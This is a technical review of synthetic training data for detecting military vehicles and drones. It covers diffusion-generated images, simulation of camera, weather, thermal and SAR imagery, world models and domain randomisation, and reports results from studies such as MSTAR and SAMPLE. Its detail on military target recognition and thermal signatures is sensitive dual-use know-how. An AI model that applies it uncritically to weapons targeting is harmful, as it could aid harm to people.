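A general image generator can draw a convincing armoured vehicle, but often not a particular model of one. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned a generator called FLUX separately for each of 15 military vehicles, using 8 or 24 photographs per vehicle. They then generated 150 images of each vehicle from written descriptions of the scene.

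Text prompts give little control over the viewing angle, so they also made a second set of images. They rendered each vehicle in Blender, extracted the edges from the render and used FLUX to fill in the edge drawing with realistic surfaces and surroundings. The generated vehicle followed the shape of the rendered one, so they could reuse the bounding box from the render.

For the images generated from text alone, another model drew the bounding boxes, and the researchers kept one box per image. One prompt mentions a passing support truck. If FLUX included the truck, the image would contain a second military vehicle with no label. Developers should check a sample of generated images for extra vehicles and misplaced boxes. They should also check details such as the number of wheels against photographs, since a generator can change these details without making the image look wrong.

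### Why rendered images are too clean

A basic renderer simulates a perfect camera, which has no lens blur, records a single instant and measures brightness without noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists lens flare, colour fringes and rolling-shutter distortion among the effects that simulated cameras omit.

*VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) renders a clean scene first and simulates the sensor afterwards, so researchers can try many cameras on one set of renders. Its model of an ordinary camera includes motion blur, noise, saturation and rounding to digital values. The simulated steps have to follow the order in a real camera, starting with the lens.

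**Lens blur.** A lens usually blurs the corners of a picture more than the centre. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) used lens-design software to calculate how a point of light spreads in each part of the picture. It then divided clean images into a grid of overlapping squares, blurred each square with its own pattern and blended the results. Focus blur also depends on distance, so the simulator needs the depth of every pixel. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) simulates both focus blur and the darkening of the corners.

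To create motion blur, the simulator renders many moments during the exposure and averages them. It must average them before clipping bright areas to white. Suppose a headlight is 100 times as bright as white and smears evenly over ten pixels. Each pixel should receive ten times the light needed to appear white, so it stays white after clipping. If the simulator clips the headlight first, each pixel gets only a tenth of that light, and the bright streak nearly disappears.

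**Rolling shutter.** Many sensors read the image one row after another, so a moving object appears to lean. If a sensor reads 1,080 rows in 10 milliseconds, a truck 2.5 m high that crosses the view at 20 metres per second leans by about ten pixels at 100 m, but by only a tenth of a pixel at 1 km. A simulator can reproduce this by taking each row from a slightly later render. The effect matters for nearby objects and for cameras on vibrating drones, but developers can usually ignore it for distant vehicles seen from a steady camera.

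**Noise.** The simulator converts light to electrons before adding noise. For example, in clear air the road might give 5,000 electrons per pixel and the truck 6,000, while haze thick enough to hide both would give 8,000. With 5 km visibility, 46% of the contrast remains at 1 km, so the difference between truck and road falls from 1,000 electrons to about 460. The haze also raises the road to about 6,600 electrons, with noise of about 82 electrons including read noise. If white is 10,000 electrons, the truck is 12 grey levels brighter than the road, with noise of about two levels. The clean render would show the truck 25 levels brighter, with no noise.

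**Processing.** Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This spreads the noise into coloured blotches. Adding separate noise to each pixel of a finished picture can't reproduce them. A better simulation discards two of the three colours at each pixel, adds the noise, and then runs the camera's colour reconstruction, smoothing and sharpening.

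The last step of the simulation should compress the images with the same video encoder and bit rate as the real system. Compressing a clean render understates the damage compression does, because noise in real footage uses up many of the available bits.

To choose a simulated camera's settings, developers can photograph plain grey cards at several exposures to measure noise, and a test chart to measure sharpness. They also need to know how sharp the simulated images already are. *SS-SFR* (2024) measured this in a simulated driving dataset before adding blur. Jungerman and colleagues fitted a simulated lidar to recordings from a real one and reduced the difference between them, but this doesn't show how closely their simulated colour images match those from a real camera.

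A good camera model also can't correct an overly clean scene. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that fine detail varies less in synthetic images than in real ones, probably because their textures are less varied. Noise adds fine detail, but it doesn't add the rust, leaves and tyre marks that a real scene contains.

### Weather, dust and occlusion

Fog is the easiest weather to simulate, because the haze formula needs only the clean image and the distance of every pixel. Panwar and colleagues used it to make three versions of each CARLA frame, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. They define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, while the test matrix uses 2%, so their 50 m equals about 65 m in the matrix.

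The boxes are the same in all versions. In the densest fog, a vehicle 100 m away keeps only 0.25% of its contrast but can still have a box. Training on such boxes may lead a detector to report objects without visual evidence, and testing on them penalises it for missing objects too faint to detect. Developers can avoid both problems by calculating each object's remaining contrast and marking its box as "ignore" if the contrast is below a chosen limit.

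The formula also assumes uniform fog lit by the sky. It leaves out drifting banks of fog and the glow around headlights, although half of the FogDrive scenes are set at night.

Simulating rain and snow requires modelling the camera's exposure and changes to surfaces as well as falling particles. A rain streak lengthens with exposure time, so a drop falling at 8 metres per second leaves a 0.8 cm streak in 1 millisecond and an 8 cm streak in 10 milliseconds. Rain also darkens the road and makes it reflective, while lying snow hides lane markings and changes the outlines of objects. The driving simulation in *SV2V-RSim* (2026), built on Unreal Engine 5, includes rain but not fog or snow.

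In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on real bad-weather footage to capture tyre splashes, windscreen wipers, reflections and settled snow. They had no matching clear videos, so they generated rough ones and replaced them with better ones as the model improved. To stop the model from altering the scene, they rewarded it when lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles kept the same outlines. They gave this reward only when the model left the weather unchanged, because snow can legitimately hide a lane marking. They report more realistic weather and fewer changes to the scene than with earlier methods.

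A simulator can treat dust as a local patch of haze. If a plume is 20 m thick and its β is 0.1 per metre, objects behind it keep exp(−2), or 14%, of their contrast. The plume's shape is harder to model because it depends on the soil, the wind and the speed of the vehicle or rotor that raises the dust. Simple dust effects also tend to leave out the plume's shadow and the dust that settles on vehicles and lenses. A generative model can draw all of these from a prompt, but the user can't set the density to a known value, so the images are more useful for training a detector than for measuring the density at which it fails.

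Simulating occlusion only requires placing something between the camera and the object. Solid walls are easy to render, but leaves and camouflage nets have gaps smaller than a pixel, so the renderer must mix their colours with the object's within each pixel. The simulator adds dirt on the lens separately, as a blurred patch.

### World models and rare conditions

A driving world model generates the next video frame from the previous frames, the vehicle's actions and instructions such as "heavy snow". *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes this as p(oₜ₊₁ | o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ, c), where o is the observations, a the actions and c the instructions. The model learns from video how scenes change, so developers don't have to program a tornado or build a 3D model of an elephant.

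Waymo's model, announced in February 2026, can produce both. Waymo also shows a flooded street, a fire and snow on palm trees, with matching camera and lidar data. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely these demonstrations resemble real events or how a detector performs on them.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) gives more numerical results, but not for rare conditions. Its model has a Fréchet video distance of 65 on the driving dataset nuScenes, better than the models it was compared with. This score compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos, and lower is better. The paper shows tigers, horses and extreme weather only in example pictures. *M4World* (2026) addresses a different weakness of earlier systems, which often placed a rare object in the first frame and then lost control of its position and direction.

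In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) measured how useful generated bad weather is for training. They drew the lanes and vehicles of real drives as simple shapes, then generated videos that followed those shapes in rain, snow, fog and other conditions. A vision-language model discarded the 3% of videos with visible faults, but it could not check whether the vehicles still matched the shapes drawn for them. Adding the videos to 2,000 real clips raised a lane detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.524 to 0.573 in fog. Ordinary image filters, which need much less computation, raised it to 0.551, giving more than half of the gain.

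Independent tests have found large faults in world models. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that no model did well on every measure. 3D reconstruction often failed on videos that looked sharp, and even attractive videos could lower the accuracy of detection or segmentation models by 30 to 50%. A detector may therefore fail on such a video because of flaws in the video itself.

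The models also misjudge how likely events are. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the start of 200 real drives and had each model generate 16 continuations per drive. It then measured quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. If a model had the right probabilities, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated values, so it would fall outside the generated range in 2/17, or 11.8%, of cases. It did so in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one example, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 continuations.

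That test covered how vehicles move, not how bad weather looks. But it means that if a driving system crashes in 1% of generated drives, its real crash rate could be quite different. World models are better suited to producing examples of a chosen rare event. Developers then have to use real records to estimate how often the event happens.

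## Simulating thermal and radar images

Thermal infrared cameras work in complete darkness, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) also works through cloud. Labelled images from either are much scarcer than labelled colour photographs, which makes simulation attractive. But an ordinary visible-light renderer doesn't calculate the heat that thermal images depend on or the radio echoes that SAR images depend on.

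### How a thermal image arises

Every object gives off infrared light, and warmer objects give off more. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) gives the total as

L = AσT⁴

where A is the surface area, σ is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 290 K (17 °C), one extra degree raises the output by about 1.4%.

Surfaces also differ in emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that they give off. An opaque surface with low emissivity reflects more radiation from its surroundings. Suppose a clear sky radiates like an object at 250 K. Painted steel at 17 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 then appears to be at 15 °C, while bare metal at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.2 appears to be at −14 °C.

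A steel vehicle warms and cools faster than the ground, so the two often reach the same temperature in the morning and in the evening. During this thermal crossover, the vehicle can almost vanish in a thermal image. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), crossover raised a YOLO detector's error score from 0.377 to 0.653, more than any other labelled condition. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) reports that thermal-only detectors also did poorly on highway traffic at noon on a 13 °C day, probably because of the warm asphalt and the camera's low resolution.

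Humid air absorbs more infrared light than dry air. If dry air passes 85% of the contrast per kilometre and humid air passes 60%, a vehicle 3 km away keeps 61% of its contrast in dry air and 22% in humid air. Crews should therefore record the humidity during trials. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) did not record it, and so could not determine whether the air had caused the haze in some of its footage.

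A running engine also creates hot spots that a cold vehicle lacks. A thermal test matrix should therefore include engine state, along with time of day, recent sunshine and humidity.

The camera's processing also changes the image. Automatic gain control maps 14- or 16-bit measurements to 256 grey levels, and the mapping depends on what is in view. If the scene spans 10 °C, a one-degree difference covers about 25 levels, but a fire that widens the range to 100 °C can reduce this to two or three. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in brightness patterns even between sets of real thermal images, and attributes them partly to gain control.

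### How a radar image arises

A SAR system sends radio pulses sideways from a moving aircraft or satellite. Software combines the echoes collected along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives the image fine detail. The software places each echo in the image by its position along the path and its distance from the radar.

The top of a building is closer to the radar than its base, so the top appears shifted towards the radar. This effect is called layover, and on flat ground the shift is h/tan θ, where h is the height and θ is the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. *SynSAR* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a roof 30 m high, viewed at θ = 35 degrees, which appears about 43 m from its true position. The building also casts a radar shadow h × tan θ long, or 21 m in this example, and a vehicle in the shadow returns no direct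 echo.

Radar images also look grainy, an effect called speckle. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, which reinforce or cancel each other almost at random. On a uniform field, the standard deviation of the speckle equals the average brightness. Averaging nine independent looks at the same ground cuts that deviation to a third, but each look uses only part of the flight path, so the image loses detail along the direction of flight.

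The viewing direction can greatly change an image. Song and colleagues compared real satellite images of 60 areas of Amsterdam, each seen from two opposite directions. The correlation between the two views was −0.07, so their pixel values were almost unrelated. A model trained on images of a vehicle from one side may not recognise it from the other.

### Why these images are harder to simulate

Unlike a visible-light renderer, a thermal simulator needs the positions of the lamps and the sun over the past few hours as well as their current positions. Suppose a truck parks with its bonnet 20 °C warmer than the air, and the difference shrinks by 63% every half hour. The bonnet is still about 7 °C warmer than the air after half an hour and 3 °C warmer after an hour, although the truck looks the same in a colour photograph throughout. Jungerman and colleagues note that existing tools avoid calculating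 how temperatures change over time by assigning fixed temperatures to surfaces or assuming a steady balance with a single heat source. Their simulator, VisionSIM, calculates the heat flow.

That calculation requires material properties that most 3D models lack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes a simulation of asphalt and aluminium over a full day, which required each material's density, specific heat, thermal conductivity and absorptivity.

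In radar images, small corners can outshine everything else. Three plates that meet at right angles send a pulse straight back, with a maximum echo of

4πa⁴/(3λ²)

for triangular plates, where a is the length of the edges that meet in the corner and λ is the wavelength. With 10 cm edges and a 3 cm wavelength, this is 0.47 m². If the ground returns 0.03 m² per square metre, the corner's echo is more than 150 times as strong as that of a 30 × 30 cm patch of ground. Doubling the edges makes it 16 times stronger still.

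A slightly wrong 3D model can therefore have its brightest points in the wrong places. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) lists such errors in vehicle models from the internet. On one armoured carrier, the rear fittings were too high and produced corner echoes that the real images don't contain. Another model had a log on the back that the simulator treated as metal.

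Pretraining also helps less, because foundation models are trained mostly on colour photographs. *Thermal-Det* (2026) tries to make up for this by translating over a million captioned colour images into thermal ones and pretraining a detector on them.

### Why high scores on MSTAR and SAMPLE mislead

The best evidence on training with synthetic images for these sensors comes from SAR target recognition, in which a model identifies the vehicle in a small radar image. Most studies use MSTAR, a public set of airborne radar images of ten vehicle classes, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the usual test, models train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and classify 3,203 taken at 15 degrees.

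Camus and colleagues cite a score of 95% on this test, but explain that the training and test images show the same vehicles, with the same equipment, in the same places, so a model could learn to recognise the ground rather than the vehicle. When they trained on one T-72 tank and tested on other T-72s with different equipment, accuracy on that class fell from 93% to 72%. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, it fell from 80% to 68%.

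The SAMPLE dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, pairs 1,345 measured images with synthetic ones of the same vehicles at the same angles. Researchers can train on one kind and test on the other, but the match is unrealistically close because the makers used 3D models of the actual vehicles, adjusted them to fit photographs and notes from the trials, and shifted the measured images to line up with the synthetic ones. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that the uniform synthetic ground still differs noticeably from the real ground in speckle and brightness. The images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle.

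SAMPLE's standard measured images may also be too easy a test for ranking good models. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) lists ten networks that all classify them with 100% accuracy.

Training only on SAMPLE's synthetic images is harder. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues raised accuracy on the measured images from 64% to 91% by adding noise, randomly switching off parts of the network and discouraging overconfident answers. Camus and colleagues then repeated the test without the artificial alignment and with extra versions of two vehicles. The best accuracy fell to 49%, but rose to 66% when they added random shifts to the training images.

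### Synthetic training with imperfect vehicle models

For a more realistic test, the 2022 study used MOCEM, a simulator that the company Scalian DS develops for the French defence ministry. MOCEM searches a 3D model for shapes that give strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. The researchers simulated images using vehicle models from the internet with generic materials, then trained only on these images and tested on MSTAR. Each row of the table adds one remedy to those in the row above.

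| Training method | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| Standard network, vehicles centred | 23.5% |
| Random shifts of up to five pixels | 43.1% |
| Random resolution, background, noise and missing bright points | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 73.4% |
| Averaging over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each image | 75.3% |

The first two rows use the background brightness that worked best on MSTAR, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. With the worst brightness tested, the result in the second row drops to 25.5%. Randomising the conditions, which the next section covers, removes the need to guess.

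The final system recognised 77% of the T-72s and 80% of the BMP-2s. It did better than the networks trained on measured images of a different T-72 or BMP-2, though those networks used none of the remedies in the table. For a vehicle whose exact equipment is unknown, synthetic images may therefore be about as useful as real images of a slightly different one.

Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, moved on to detection, where a model has to find vehicles in a large scene but not name them. They pasted MOCEM vehicles, again with generic materials and imperfect shapes, into real radar backgrounds to train two detectors, then tested the detectors on real vehicles pasted into other real backgrounds.

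| Detector | Average precision at 25% overlap | At 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89.3 | 49.2 |
| RetinaNet | 91.4 | 83.2 |

The detectors found most vehicles, but Faster R-CNN placed its boxes loosely. Pasting could have left marks that revealed the vehicles, so the researchers also pasted in simulated trees and houses, which the detectors mostly ignored. The labels are still a weakness, because the boxes around the real vehicles came from a segmentation network trained on MOCEM images and so aren't independent of the simulator.

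Better simulation has since raised recognition accuracy further. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer simulator that traces rays through up to five bounces. With the same vehicle models and materials, accuracy on MSTAR was 80.6% after training on MOCEM images, 86.4% with Salsa images and 87.9% with both. The model trained on both still mistook a fifth of the T-72s for T-62s, a similar tank. If confusing the two tanks is not counted as an error, its accuracy is 92.1%.

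Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, found that accuracy improved when they simulated echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Accuracy was 77.9% without these echoes, 79.4% with perfectly flat ground and between 82.3% and 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground. Mixing all nine gave 87%, about the same as the best single surface, and didn't require knowing which surface was best. Salsa made each set of 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, whereas the MOCEM images for the 2022 study had taken two weeks on two ordinary computers.

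These results are strong for models trained without measured images of vehicles. But the simulators' developers obtained the results themselves and have tested on MSTAR since 2022, so some of the improvement may come from choices that happen to suit that dataset. They report similar accuracy in a blind test with other vehicles and another radar, but give no figures. The MSTAR test also contains no vehicles outside the ten classes, so it doesn't measure how often a model would mistake an unfamiliar truck for a tank.

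### Simulating whole radar scenes

Song and colleagues simulated landscapes with buildings, roads and trees, trained models on these images alone and tested them on real radar images.

| Task | Trained on simulation | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning radar and optical images to within 10 pixels | 69.6% | 65.5% |
| Labelling land cover (mean IoU) | 23.4 | 36.7 |
| Building height in Rotterdam (average error) | 7.7 m | 6.7 m (same city), 8.5 m (Amsterdam) |
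| Building height in Amsterdam (average error) | 7.5 m | 5.4 m (same city), 8.8 m (Rotterdam) |

Training on simulated images worked better than training on real images from a different city, but worse than training on real images from the test city. How physically realistic the simulator had to be depended on the task. For alignment, crude images with speckle but no layover were enough to reach 66.2%. For land cover, adding layover, realistic echoes and multiple bounces raised the score from 12.0 to 23.4.

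Song and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator to turn optical images into radar images. Models trained on its output did worse on all three tasks than models trained on images from the physics-based simulation. In Amsterdam, the simulated images had a correlation of 0.37 with real images from the same direction, while the generated images had almost no correlation with real images from either direction.

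### Turning colour images into thermal ones

Colour drone images with labelled vehicles are plentiful, so translating them into thermal images would save a lot of work. But a colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine is warm, so a translation model can only estimate this from its training examples.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained models to translate colour images into thermal ones, using paired images from three drone datasets. They then translated colour images from two other datasets, Kust4K and VTUAV, kept the original vehicle boxes and added the results to a detector's real thermal training images. The table shows the detector's mAP on real thermal images from these two datasets. Kust4K resembles the original three, while the VTUAV drones flew much lower.

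| Images added from the new dataset | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Colour converted to grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translated by Stable Diffusion, three versions of each | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Grey plus one translated version | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Translated by an image-editing model | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real thermal | 67.5 | 52.3 |

On Kust4K, translation gained 9.3 points and plain grey images gained 8.5. Most of the benefit there came from showing the detector new places, angles and vehicle sizes, which requires no thermal information. Translation helped more on VTUAV, where it beat grey images by 4.7 points. The editing model hurt detection because it sometimes moved the vehicles, so the boxes no longer matched them.

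Eker and colleagues had to discard image pairs that software couldn't align, and most of these were dark. The method therefore has the fewest examples of night scenes, which are a main reason to use a thermal camera.

### Synthetic thermal images of drones

Liiv and colleagues made synthetic thermal images to train detectors that spot drones from the ground. An image generator made the backgrounds, Blender added glowing 3D drones, and software added noise and blur. The table gives the detectors' mAP on 3,000 real thermal images.

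| Training images | RF-DETR-L | YOLOv13-L | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 synthetic | 46.3 | 38.2 | 28.7 |
| 100 real | 69.8 | 59.3 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 synthetic, then 100 real | 71.3 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

For the two newer detectors, 100 real images helped far more than 20,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic images raised the best detector's score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance because the researchers trained each model once.

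The synthetic drones were too uniform. Real ones have warm and cool parts with sharp edges between them, and the strength of those edges varied more than four times as much as in the synthetic drones. The synthetic scenes also lacked automatic gain control. Liiv and colleagues call their images "IR-like" and recommend adding heat flow and gain control to the simulation. Their test images contain no birds, so the scores don't measure how often the detectors would mistake a bird for a drone.

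## Training on simulated images alone

The synthetic thermal drones in the previous section were too uniform, and detectors trained on them did poorly on real images. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's settings at random so that real images fall within the range seen in training. Developers can then train a model without any real images of the object, though they still need some to test it.

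### Domain randomisation step by step

To train a truck detector, a developer lists the settings the simulator can change, such as the truck's paint, its distance and the position of the sun. The developer gives each setting a range and a rule for drawing values from it. For every image, the program draws a new value for each setting, renders the scene and saves the labels. The developer then trains the detector on the whole set as if the images were photographs.

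Let ξ stand for all the settings of one scene, x(ξ) for the rendered image and y(ξ) for its labels. Training adjusts the model f to minimise

E[L(f(x(ξ)), y(ξ))]

where L is the loss and E is the average over random settings.

A low average loss is useful only if enough of the rendered images resemble real ones. Suppose a share q of them do. The loss is never negative, so the average is at least q times the loss on those images, which gives

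loss on realistic images ≤ average loss / q

If a network's average loss on simulated images is 0.02 and the share of those images that are realistic, q, is 10%, its average loss on the realistic images is at most 0.02 divided by q, or 0.2. If the ranges of the simulation settings are so narrow that q is zero, the formula sets no limit. Very wide ranges also weaken the limit because they make q small. With ten independent settings, if real conditions fill half of each range, only one image in 1,024 is realistic in every respect, and the limit rises to about 20. Networks usually do much better than this worst case, because what they learn under one setting helps under others.

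How values are drawn matters as well as their range. If visibility is drawn uniformly between 1 and 23 km, fewer than 5% of the images have a visibility below 2 km, compared with 22% if every doubling of visibility is equally likely.

### Early results

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on simulated images to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. They made no attempt at realism and gave each surface a random plain colour, colour gradient or checkerboard. They also varied the lights, the camera and the other objects on the table. The networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average in 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulated images, so some of the sim-to-real gap remained.

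The researchers then left out parts of the method. The table gives the average error on real images in centimetres.

| Training images | Object alone | Other objects on the table | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving the other objects out of the training images increased errors, but a test with isolated objects would not have shown this. Errors also rose significantly when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures.

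The geometry was much closer to reality than the colours. The simulated camera stayed within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around the real camera's approximate position, and the table's height never changed.

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues applied the method to cars. They covered 36 car models with random photographs, added floating shapes and up to 12 lights, and put a random photograph behind each scene. They compared training on 100,000 of these images with training on 2,500 from Virtual KITTI, a set of rendered streets that closely copies the real driving dataset KITTI. The table shows average precision at 50% overlap on 500 real KITTI images.

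| Detector | Trained on randomised images | Trained on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

Training on the crude images gave better results with two detectors and slightly worse results with the strongest one. All the scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test images to decide when to stop training. They also counted only cars more than 40 pixels high, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detectors find distant vehicles.

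In a separate test, a version of Faster R-CNN scored 73.7 with everything randomised. Fixing the light lowered the score to 67.6, and leaving out the random textures lowered it to 69.0. Removing the floating shapes lowered it by only 1.1 points.

Later robotics work also found that textures matter. In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), random textures cut the error in locating a real cube from 7.55 to 2.52 cm, and varying the colours of objects helped further. When the scene's appearance changed, a model trained only on simulation had an error of 1.39 cm, compared with 3.08 cm for one trained on a limited set of real images.

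### Variety against realism

Developers with limited time have to choose between making a simulator more varied and making it more realistic. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) made an early argument for realism in *Driving in the Matrix*. They trained a car detector on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. With 50,000 game images, it beat a detector trained on 2,975 real images from Cityscapes when both were tested on KITTI. But each game image seemed to be less useful for training than a real one, which the researchers attribute to the game's smaller variation in lighting, colour and texture.

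Hofmeijer and colleagues report that, in several studies, adding variation often improved results on real images more than adding realism did. Some of the evidence comes from the Dutch defence research institute TNO. *The effect of simulation variety* (Eker, Heslinga and colleagues, 2023) trained a military vehicle detector on rendered images and tested it on real ones. It varied the number of images, the backgrounds, the 3D models and their textures, the distance and the rotation. A follow-up, *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, 2024), found that variation in the simulation still mattered even when more real images were available.

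TNO has also found that the shape of the vehicle needs to be accurate. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024), detectors had to distinguish 15 military vehicles. They recognised vehicles with detailed 3D models much more often than those with crude ones. For example, the T-90 tank's model had 12,261 polygons, while the M109 self-propelled gun's had 625.

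The researchers simplified the models to about 1,000 polygons each, hoping to treat the classes more equally. At the stronger of two settings, mAP on real images fell from 34.9 to 29.6 for one detector and from 35.1 to 29.6 for another. The detectors became less biased towards the vehicles with detailed models, but Eker and colleagues conclude that improving the crude models would be better than degrading the good ones. They add that texture quality and accurate shape may matter more than polygon count.

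The benefit of realistic lighting is less clear. *The Power of Light* (2026) tested whether detectors of toy-truck parts improve when the simulator includes light that bounces off other surfaces before it reaches the object. One simulated camera looked down from near the ceiling lamps and the other looked from the side. The table shows how changes to the scene affected mAP on real images, in percentage points.

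| Change to the simulated scene | Dim light | Medium light | Bright light |
|---|---|---|---|
| White floor added, background still black (side camera) | +5.1 | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Factory added, background still the floor (overhead camera) | 0 | +0.7 | −5.3 |
| Factory added, also visible in the background (side camera) | 0 | +8.7 | +15.6 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of light, and in those rows the extra reflections sometimes made results worse. Bright light already washed out the surfaces seen by the overhead camera, and reflections from the factory added to the problem. The large gains in the last row came from changing the lighting and background together, so they can't be attributed to lighting alone. The researchers also turned off ordinary image augmentation, which might have provided some of the same benefit with less effort.

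### Which factors mattered in SynthRender

Araya-Martinez and colleagues tested realism and variety in the same experiment. They trained detectors on 4,000 images from their tool SynthRender and tested them on 508 real photographs of 32 small factory parts. The starting version of the images had varied backgrounds, but the materials were hand-made, the light was white, and the parts could float. They then added one factor after another, and removed factors one at a time from the full version. They trained detectors on each version six times.

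| Factor | Adds mainly | Effect on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Letting parts fall and settle under gravity | Realism | Largest gain when added alone, largest loss when removed |
| Random light colours | Variety | Clear gain, but smaller than gravity's |
| More dimly lit scenes | Variety | Very small gain on top of light colours |
| Geometry of the real camera | Realism | Further gain |
| Random materials on the parts | Variety | mAP50 rose from 92.5 to 95.1 |

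For the dimly lit scenes, the tool sets the light to the maximum multiplied by u^γ, where u rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the set of images. With γ = 2, half the images get less than a quarter of the maximum light. This avoids too many overexposed images, but it didn't help on a second dataset of robot parts.

Random materials also gave better results than realistic ones on shapes reconstructed from photographs. For the same shapes, mAP50 was 92.8 with random materials and 86.6 with the photographed surfaces, probably because the photographed surfaces kept the lighting they were recorded in.

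Replacing the random backgrounds with scans of the real test site made almost no difference (92.1 compared with 92.5). This suggests that the factory background in *The Power of Light* may have helped because it replaced an empty one, and that random backgrounds might have worked just as well.

These studies support combining realistic shapes, placement and camera geometry with varied lighting, backgrounds and surfaces. But the best evidence comes from small parts at close range, and the right balance between realism and variation could be different for vehicles a few dozen pixels wide.

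In the SynthRender tests, random materials helped the detector find shiny steel balls but made it more likely to mistake rubber rings for washers of the same outline. It therefore makes sense to randomise a vehicle's paint if its owner may repaint it, but not a marking that the detector needs to tell two classes apart.

### Restoring variation in fine detail

Fine detail tends to vary too little in synthetic images. Developers can measure this by splitting synthetic and real images into wave patterns, as in Fourier mixing, and comparing how much the amplitudes of the finest patterns vary from image to image in each set.

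An augmentation method called PASTA (Proportional Amplitude Spectrum Training Augmentation) corrects this by multiplying each amplitude by a random factor:

A′ = A(1 + ε)

Here A is the original amplitude and ε is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that is larger for finer patterns. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 for a broad pattern with an amplitude of 100, the new amplitude would usually be between 90 and 110. If it is 0.5 for a fine pattern with an amplitude of 4, the new amplitude would usually be between 2 and 6, a much larger relative change.

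Like Fourier mixing, PASTA does not change the phases, so the box labels remain valid. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, it significantly improves detection on real images, especially when combined with RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen edits to each image.

PASTA only strengthens or weakens patterns that are already in the image, so it can't add missing mud or leaves. Developers should compare their synthetic images with real ones from the intended camera. A long-range camera blurs away much of the fine detail that a close-up photograph contains, and adding that detail to the training images could make them less like the real ones.

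### How randomisation goes wrong

Scores on synthetic images can hide most of the problems described here. In the SynthRender tests, the versions with random and hand-made materials both scored 99.3 on synthetic validation images, but 95.1 and 92.5 respectively on real images. Developers therefore need a small set of real validation images, separate from the final test set.

If the simulator's settings cover too narrow a range, the model does well on synthetic images but fails on real ones with unfamiliar light, colours or distances. Developers can find which setting to widen by sorting the errors on real images by condition. If most of the missed trucks are in low sun, for instance, the simulator probably needs lower sun angles.

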